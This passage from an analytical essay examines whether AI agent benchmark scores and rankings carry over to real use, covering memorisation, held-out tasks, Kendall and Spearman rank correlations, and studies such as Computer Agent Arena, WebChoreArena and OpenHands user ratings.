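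Training on similar tasks may also account for part of a high score. The developers of OSWorld 2.0 published its tasks, websites and recordings of agents' attempts, and other companies can learn from these. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra had "targeted training for professional environments", but does not say that these environments resembled OSWorld 2.0. Such training might well make an agent more useful at work, but it also makes the benchmark a less independent test of the agent's competence.

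### Private tasks and recent ones

Tasks that developers have never seen can rule out memorised answers. Harvey AI's Legal Agent Benchmark, in which agents prepare legal documents, has a public set and a private one. Claude Fable 5.1 met every requirement in 19.1% of 1,235 public tasks and 16.7% of 120 private ones. The 2.4-point gap is within the private score's margin of error of nearly 7 points, so there is no clear sign of memorisation. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic ran the public tasks in its own harness and Artificial Analysis ran the private ones in another.

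AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, tests agents on office tasks in a simulated company. Its leaderboard uses only private tasks, which are based on patterns in customers' real workflows. Claude Fable 5 scored 17.05% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. If the tasks have stayed private, memorised answers can't explain these gains. Training on similar business tasks still could, because the private tasks come from the same source as the benchmark's other tasks.

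Recent material is another way to get unseen tasks. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, a security benchmark in which agents turn known software faults into working attacks. The company was concerned that models had been exposed to the older faults, so it built a new version from faults dating from the previous three months:

| | ExploitBench | Recent faults |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
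| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Memorization doesn't explain all of Astra's 61-point drop. The recent faults may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI may have scored the two versions differently. But a perfect score on the older set was a poor predictor of the success rate on new faults. Astra kept its lead over Sol, which suggests that the newer model really is better at this work.

### User tasks like and unlike OSWorld's

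Benchmarks usually differ in their graders and harnesses as well as their tasks, but in Computer Agent Arena, users judge all the agents on the same platform. Wang and colleagues sampled 1,000 of the users' tasks, had GPT-4o sort them by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and checked the sorting by hand. They then rated each agent separately on each group, based on which of two agents the users preferred.

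Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first in both groups. UI-TARS-1.5, a model that ByteDance trained to operate computers, did better relative to the others on tasks that resembled OSWorld's. Wang and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks often overestimate agents that fit a narrow range of tasks.

The design is good because each rating measures an agent relative to other agents. If one group of tasks is harder for every agent by a similar amount, the ratings should hardly change, so difficulty is a less likely explanation than it was for WebVoyager. UI-TARS-1.5 may still have been better at OSWorld-like tasks for another reason, such as more training on the same applications.

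The result may also be partly due to chance. If the two groups were about equal in size, each of the seven agents would have had at most about 140 votes per group. The standard error of a rating would then be around 30 points, while all the ratings lie within a range of roughly 120. The result is therefore suggestive evidence that agents can fit OSWorld's style, but it doesn't show how many points of an OSWorld score come from doing so. The agents also date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ.

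### What to hold out of training

Generators make it easy to train agents on tasks like those in a test. NNetNav, AgentTrek and AutoSurfer all produce training data, and the best agent on EntWorld had been trained for the benchmark's software. AutoSurfer's small model was trained on a copy of Reddit before it attempted WebArena's Reddit tasks, so it was already familiar with the site, even though people had written the test tasks separately.

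"Unseen tasks" can therefore mean several things, depending on what the developers held out, that is, kept out of training:

| Held out | New to the agent | What it may still know from training |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Names, dates and prices | The steps that the template requires |
| Templates | The type of request | The site's menus and forms |
| Sites | The pages and their layout | The generator's habits |
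| The whole generator | All of the above | Only what different generators have in common |

GTA shows why evaluators sometimes need to hold out the whole generator. GTA builds each question from two pages, so an agent trained on its questions could learn to stop after finding two pieces of evidence. That habit would work just as well on new GTA questions about new websites, but it would fail when a real user's question needs five pages.

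A test on held-out sites needs many sites. Suppose an agent's success rate varies from site to site with a standard deviation of 15 points. The average over three held-out sites then has a standard error of 8.7 points (15/√3), however many tasks each site has. With 20 sites, the standard error is 3.4 points. A test on held-out generators likewise needs many generators, and very few benchmarks use more than one.

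A test doesn't always need to hold out so much. A company that runs ServiceNow would want an agent with practice in ServiceNow, just as it might prefer an employee who already knows the software. New values are a fair test if the company only needs the 33 operations in WorkArena, but if it wants an agent that can learn the next system it buys, the test needs software the agent has never practised on.

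Customers usually can't check which of these tests a score represents, because the leading companies publish little about their training tasks. Benchmark developers can avoid this problem by keeping a whole generator private and producing new tasks for each model. But then outsiders can't inspect the tasks or the grader, and researchers found many of the faults in public benchmarks through outside audits.

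## Whether benchmark rankings hold in real use

The last of the five premises is that benchmark results carry over to real use. An agent can do well on tasks it has never practised and still disappoint its users. To test this premise, researchers would run several agents on a benchmark, give the same agents real work and compare the results. Few have tried anything close to this, and most of them compared the agents' rankings rather than their success rates.

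### Two measures of agreement between rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, counts pairs of agents. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then for n agents without ties

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator of τ is the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in the same order is (τ + 1)/2, so a τ of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree on the order of 90% of pairs.

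Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, uses the distance that each agent moves. If d is the difference between an agent's two ranks, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ squares the distance each agent moves between the two rankings, so one agent that moves four places lowers it more than four agents that move one place each. For the same two rankings, ρ is usually somewhat higher than Kendall's τ, so a ρ from one study shouldn't be compared directly with a τ from another.

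### The Arena's leaderboard

Users of Computer Agent Arena watch recordings of two anonymous agents attempting their task, then vote for the better one or declare a tie. Wang and colleagues turned 2,201 votes on 12 agents into ratings. On this scale, an agent rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of contests between the two.

| Agent | Rating | Votes | Marked correct by users |
|---|---|---|---|
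| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1167 | 416 | 52.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1140 | 507 | 52.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 1092 | 533 | 49.9% |
| Operator | 1064 | 511 | 37.4% |
| CoAct-1 | 1043 | 110 | 41.8% |
| OpenCUA | 1023 | 109 | 38.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1023 | 425 | 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | 1002 | 108 | 34.3% |
| o4-mini | 895 | 266 | 15.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 895 | 504 | 15.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 837 | 432 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 829 | 377 | 11.8% |

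All of these agents date from 2024 and 2025. The question is whether scores on OSWorld's human-written tasks would have predicted their ranking.

Wang and colleagues report "striking ranking reversals" between the Arena and older benchmarks. Their comparison chart gives OSWorld ranks for five of the agents. But the chart puts Operator third in the Arena and UI-TARS-1.5 fourth, while the leaderboard has them the other way round:

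| Agent | OSWorld | Arena, leaderboard | Arena, chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Five agents make ten pairs. With the leaderboard's order, the OSWorld and Arena rankings differ on only one pair, UI-TARS-1.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so τ is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8, and ρ is 0.9. With the chart's order, they also differ on UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator, which lowers τ to 0.6 and ρ to 0.7.

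The leaderboard is more likely to be right, since it matches the paper's text. The discrepancy hardly matters, though, because there are too few votes to tell which agent is better. UI-TARS-1.5 leads Operator by only 28 points, and with about 500 votes for each agent, the standard error of that gap is around 20 points.

OSWorld puts at least eight of the ten pairs of agents in the same order as the Arena, so "striking" overstates the difference between the two rankings. Both disagreements involve UI-TARS-1.5, the agent that did relatively better on the users' OSWorld-like tasks.

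The disagreement with WebVoyager is larger, and WebVoyager is the more relevant benchmark because most of its tasks are generated. The chart ranks four of the agents on it, with Operator first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet third. For WebVoyager, τ is 0 with the leaderboard's order and 0.33 with the chart's order. For Online-Mind2Web, τ is 0.33 with the leaderboard's order and 0 with the chart's.

### How little five agents can show

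If the OSWorld and Arena rankings were unrelated, all 120 possible Arena orders of the five agents would be equally likely. One order matches OSWorld exactly, four differ from it on one pair and nine differ on two. A τ of 0.8 or more would occur by chance in 5 of the 120 cases. Counting equally strong disagreement, the probability is 10/120, or 0.083. The probability of agreement or disagreement at least as strong as a τ of 0.6 is 28/120, or 0.233.

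Neither result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With five agents, only a perfect match or a perfect reversal of the rankings would be significant (p = 2/120, or 0.017). The four agents ranked on WebVoyager are too few for even a perfect match to reach that level (p = 2/24, or 0.083).

That doesn't mean that the rankings are unrelated. Five agents simply can't distinguish a good forecast from a mediocre one. These are approximate 95% intervals for the true correlation if a study observes a ρ of 0.8:

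| Agents compared | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.3 to 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.4 to 0.94 |
| 30 | 0.6 to 0.90 |

The agreement between the two rankings also depends on which agents are compared. CoAct-1, an agent that can write code as well as click, isn't in the chart, but Wang and colleagues mention elsewhere in the paper that it scored 60.1% on the corrected version of OSWorld, the best result at the time. If CoAct-1 is added, ranked first on OSWorld and fifth in the Arena, the two rankings disagree on 5 of 15 pairs and τ falls from 0.8 to 0.33.

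On the corrected OSWorld, CoAct-1 scored 60.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 41.4% with 100 steps. In the Arena, CoAct-1's success rate was 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4's was 52.0%. CoAct-1's Arena rating is based on only 110 votes, but it is more than 120 points below Claude Sonnet 4's, a gap of roughly three standard errors. The benchmark and the Arena differ in step limits and in who judges success, so the exact changes mean little. But CoAct-1's rate fell while Claude Sonnet 4's rose, so the benchmark didn't distort both in the same way.

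Wang and colleagues think that CoAct-1 often used code where clicking would have worked better. It was competitive on technical tasks such as debugging. They also note that its tool errors don't appear in the screen recordings. Voters may therefore have had trouble judging an agent that does much of its work off screen, in which case its Arena ranking would partly reflect a flaw in the Arena's method.

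### How close the Arena is to real use

The users chose their own tasks, which makes the Arena a better stand-in for real use than another benchmark would be. But Wang and colleagues removed tasks that needed an online account, a payment or a change to the system. Those include most of the tasks where a mistake would have serious consequences. The agents also worked on rented machines, so the results had no lasting effect on the users.

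Most of the users were paid, but according to an appendix, only 481 of the 821 paid participants cast valid votes, 682 in total. The 237 unpaid users cast about 1,500 votes, an average of more than six each. People who visit a research site to test agents, some of them repeatedly, are probably keener on the technology than the average office worker.

Votes don't measure quite the same thing as success either. The rankings by rating and by share of attempts marked correct disagree on 5 of the 66 pairs of agents (τ = 0.85). Operator, for example, ranks above CoAct-1 and OpenCUA by rating, even though users marked a smaller share of its attempts correct. Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. OSWorld doesn't measure skill at asking questions, because its agents have no user to ask.

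The Arena's ranking also depends on its limit of 50 steps per agent. When the researchers cut 100 pairs of recordings to the first 15 steps and had three annotators vote again, the new ranking had a ρ of 0.71 with the old one. They also changed votes at random to test how sensitive the ranking was. Changing 20% of the votes gave a τ of 0.76 with the original ranking, and changing 30% gave 0.61. OSWorld's ranking therefore matches the Arena's about as closely as the Arena's ranking with noisy votes does, at least for the five agents in the chart.

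### Similar chores on real websites

Instead of asking users to vote, the team behind *WebChoreArena* took its benchmark's kind of task to the live web. The benchmark's 532 tasks, set on WebArena's imitation sites, are only lightly generated, because people chose the values as well as writing the templates. For comparison, the researchers wrote 70 chores for real websites and ran three models on them:

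| Model | Imitation sites | Real sites | Real tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 22 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 17 of 70 |
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | 4 of 70 |

The three models rank in the same order on the benchmark and on the real sites, but three models have only six possible orders, so this would happen by chance one time in six. GPT-4o was also expected to come last, since it failed nearly everything on the benchmark. The only informative comparison is between GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They differ by five tasks on the real sites, and the standard error of that difference is also about five tasks, or somewhat less if the two models tended to pass the same ones.

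The benchmark predicted success rates on real tasks poorly. GPT-5's benchmark score of 48.3% implied that it would pass about 34 of the 70 real tasks, but it passed 22. For both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the success rate on real tasks was about 65% of the benchmark score. If that ratio held for other agents, a buyer could estimate their real success rates by multiplying their benchmark scores by 0.65, but two models are far too few to rely on.

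The lower rates don't come only from the move to live sites. The 70 tasks were new, so they may have been harder or easier than those in the benchmark. The researchers also report that many sites blocked the agent for security reasons and that changing content made answers hard to check. Because no user had asked for these tasks, the experiment is a better test of whether imitation sites behave like real ones than of whether the agents would satisfy users.

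*WebChoreArena* also shows that changing the software around the models can reverse one pair in a ranking of five, even when the tasks stay the same. The team ran five models on the same 532 tasks in two agent programs, BrowserGym and AgentOccam. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4 by 5.4 points in AgentOccam but lost to it by 0.6 in BrowserGym. The other nine pairs kept their order, so τ is 0.8, the same as between OSWorld and the Arena's leaderboard.

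### A fully generated benchmark

Of the benchmarks in these comparisons, only WebForge is generated from start to finish. Yuan and colleagues say a formal correlation study was beyond the scope of their work. They informally compare WebForge with 100 hard browsing tasks, but only two models were tested on both. Those tasks come from four other benchmarks, so even with many more shared models, the comparison could have shown only that benchmarks agree with each other.

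GPT-5.2's result on WebForge can't be treated as a match for GPT-5's results on the other tasks. WebForge scores GPT-5-Mini, a small and cheap model, at 60.4% and GPT-5.2 at 59.5%. Since the small model did about as well as GPT-5.2, these scores don't show where GPT-5 would have ranked.

WebForge's results do let us check whether a ranking on one kind of generated task holds on another. For the ten tested models that received screenshots, the rankings on the 115 consumer transactions and the 160 information-finding tasks correlate with a τ of about 0.76. Much of this fairly high agreement comes from models that are weak at both kinds of task. Among the five best models at transactions, three of the ten pairs reverse order on information-finding. All three involve Gemini 3 Flash, which ranks second at transactions and sixth at finding information.

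With so few tasks of each kind, each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so chance could explain some of these reversals. But they appeared even though the generator, grader and browser were the same throughout. A shop that chose an agent for its ability to find information might well pick the wrong one for handling orders, and real orders would differ from WebForge's in many more ways.

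### Public and hidden rankings in a contest

The 149-team contest mentioned at the start concerned industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment, so it provides no direct evidence about web or desktop agents. It is useful because the organisers ranked the same entries twice. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) explain in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that all entries ran on one model, Llama 3 70B. Entrants could change either how the system planned a job or how it carried out the plan.

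The organisers drew the public tasks from a fixed set and used unfamiliar types of equipment for the hidden ones. The public and hidden rankings correlated fairly well for planning (ρ = 0.69) but not for execution (ρ = −0.13). In execution, the public leader's score fell from 72.73% on the public tasks to 45.45% on the hidden ones, while two other teams rose from 45.45% to 63.64%.

These moves look dramatic partly because there were only 11 public and 11 hidden tasks. The leader went from eight passes to five, and the other two teams went from five to seven. If a team would pass half of all such tasks, its pass rate on a sample of 11 has a standard error of 15 percentage points.

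Noise of that size lowers a correlation even if both tests measure the same ability. The expected correlation is roughly

variance in ability / (variance in ability + variance from chance)

If the teams' true abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, which is only a guess, the expected correlation between public and hidden scores would be 10²/(10² + 15²), or about 0.3. With 13 teams, an observed correlation of −0.13 is easily compatible with that. The execution result is therefore weak evidence that public rankings are worthless, although Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores "carry no signal" about hidden ones. It does give good reason not to choose an agent on the basis of 11 tasks.

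Hidden planning scores were 11.3 points lower than public ones on average. The hidden tasks may have been harder, but the gap could also come from how the organisers chose the entries. They took each team's best public submission, and the best of several scores is partly due to luck. Luck raises the reported score in the same way whenever a developer tries several versions of an agent on a benchmark and reports the highest result.

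### User ratings of software agents

The closest thing to a test in real use is a study of programming. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026, a different team from Graph2Eval's) studied OpenHands, an open-source agent that people use for everyday coding. Each new conversation got one of two models at random, and users could rate the agent's work from one to five stars. Without random assignment, people with harder problems might have chosen the stronger model. About 15,000 users took part in more than 36,000 sessions, but they rated only 1,747 sessions.

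The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4, and later Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-5. They matched seven types of work to seven existing benchmarks and checked whether a model's lead on a benchmark went with a lead in ratings. For the second comparison, positive numbers favour GPT-5:

| Type of work | Difference in user ratings | Difference on benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build checks | 24.1% | 28.9% |
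| Fixing faults in existing code | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Testing code | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described faults | −6.1% | 15.8% |
| Research | −7.8% | 14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | 19.0% |

GPT-5 leads on six of the seven benchmarks, but programmers in the trial preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of work. Overall, they rated GPT-5 almost 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4.

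Chen and colleagues also report the Pearson correlation between the two columns. It uses the sizes of the differences instead of ranks, and it runs across types of work instead of agents. They report 0.66 for the two Claude models. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, they report −0.11 in the text and −0.18 in the table, but the numbers in the table produce about +0.30. With seven points, none of these values differs clearly from zero. The reversal in the overall preference is the stronger finding, and it doesn't depend on the correlation.

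The rows are uncertain too, since some types of work had as few as 35 ratings. Judging by the prediction errors in the paper, ratings vary by about 1.2 stars from session to session. With 35 ratings for each model, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.3 stars, or 7% of the average rating. With an error that large, only the differences in the first and last rows are clearly different from zero.

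Star ratings reflect more than whether the agent finished the job, since someone may give a low rating to an agent that finished but was slow or hard to talk to. Ratings correlated only weakly (about 0.12) with whether the agent uploaded finished code to the shared project. But people uploaded code 16% less often with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 and sent 32% fewer messages, which suggests that they gave up sooner. GPT-5's lower ratings therefore probably reflect real difficulties, at least in part.

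The row for administrative tasks is the closest to office work. Its benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company. In both comparisons, users preferred the model that scored higher on the benchmark, but this would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

### Why a stable ranking is not a forecast

The evidence for stable rankings within a benchmark looks very strong compared with these results. Ndzomga studied eight agent benchmarks, one of which had results for 101 agents. He kept only tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed, because very easy and very hard tasks don't separate agents. This cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and left the rankings almost unchanged. Even for agent programs he had left out when selecting tasks, the best method ordered 90% of pairs correctly.

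That result is useful to anyone who pays for evaluations. But the reduced benchmark is a subset of the full one, with the same environment, grader and style of task writing, so anything that unfairly favours an agent on one also favours it on the other.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent's score is the sum of three parts: its real ability, an advantage that exists only on this benchmark, such as training on similar tasks, and chance. Let the standard deviations across agents be 10, 10 and 4 points. Two separate halves of the benchmark, each with that much noise, share the first two parts, so their correlation is

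(10² + 10²) / (10² + 10² + 4²) = 0.93

Real work shares only the first part. Even if someone could measure success at work perfectly, its correlation with the score would be

10 / √(10² + 10² + 4²) = 0.68

These values are invented, but as the benchmark-specific advantage grew, the first correlation would stay high while the second would fall towards zero. A generator makes this problem easy to overlook because it can produce thousands of new tasks on which the ranking hardly changes.

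Comparing different benchmarks is a harder test, since they share less. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel et al.) cites an analysis of six varied agent benchmarks whose rank correlations with each other ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. This limits how well they can all predict the same outcome. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.32, they can't both correlate above 0.81 with users' results for the same agents. One of them could exceed 0.81, but the comparison doesn't show which.

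The same paper proposes ranking agents by predictive validity and sets out three tests. The first compares a benchmark with tasks held back from it, the second compares one type of equipment with another, and the third rewords the tasks and adds distractions. All three would catch problems that an ordinary leaderboard misses, but none measures an outcome outside the benchmark, which predictive validity in Cronbach and Meehl's sense requires. An agent could keep its rank in all three tests and still be useless to a maintenance crew, for instance because it takes too long or can't access the right records.

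### The comparison nobody has made

Each of these studies lacks something that a test of the fifth premise would need:

| Comparison | How generated the benchmark was | What stood for real use | Number compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer Agent Arena | OSWorld: hand-written. WebVoyager: mostly generated | Votes on users' own tasks | 5 and 4 agents |
| WebChoreArena | Hand-written templates and values | Researchers' chores on live sites | 3 models |
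| WebForge | Fully generated | Tasks from other benchmarks | 1 shared pair of models |
| Maintenance contest | Fixed set of tasks | Hidden tasks | 20 and 13 teams |
| OpenHands | Seven existing benchmarks, mostly for software | Ratings during everyday coding | 3 models |

None of these studies compares the only fully generated benchmark among them with outcomes from real use, such as completion rates or logs from deployed web or desktop agents. The only study set in everyday work is about programming. The Comet data come from real use, but the reported shares show what people asked the agent to do, not how often it succeeded.

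A company with a deployed browser agent could assign each new request at random to one of a dozen agents, record whether the user got the intended result, rank the agents by success rate, and compare that ranking with the one from a generated benchmark. It would need about 1,500 requests per agent, or 18,000 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 65%.

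A popular product could collect that many requests quickly, but finding out whether each one succeeded is harder. OpenHands had twice that many sessions, and users rated only one in twenty. The users who left ratings had sent more messages than those who didn't, so they weren't a random sample. A company could instead pay people to check a random selection of requests, but they would have to read customers' emails and orders. A simulated shop avoids both problems, because its state shows whether the order went through and its customers are fictional.
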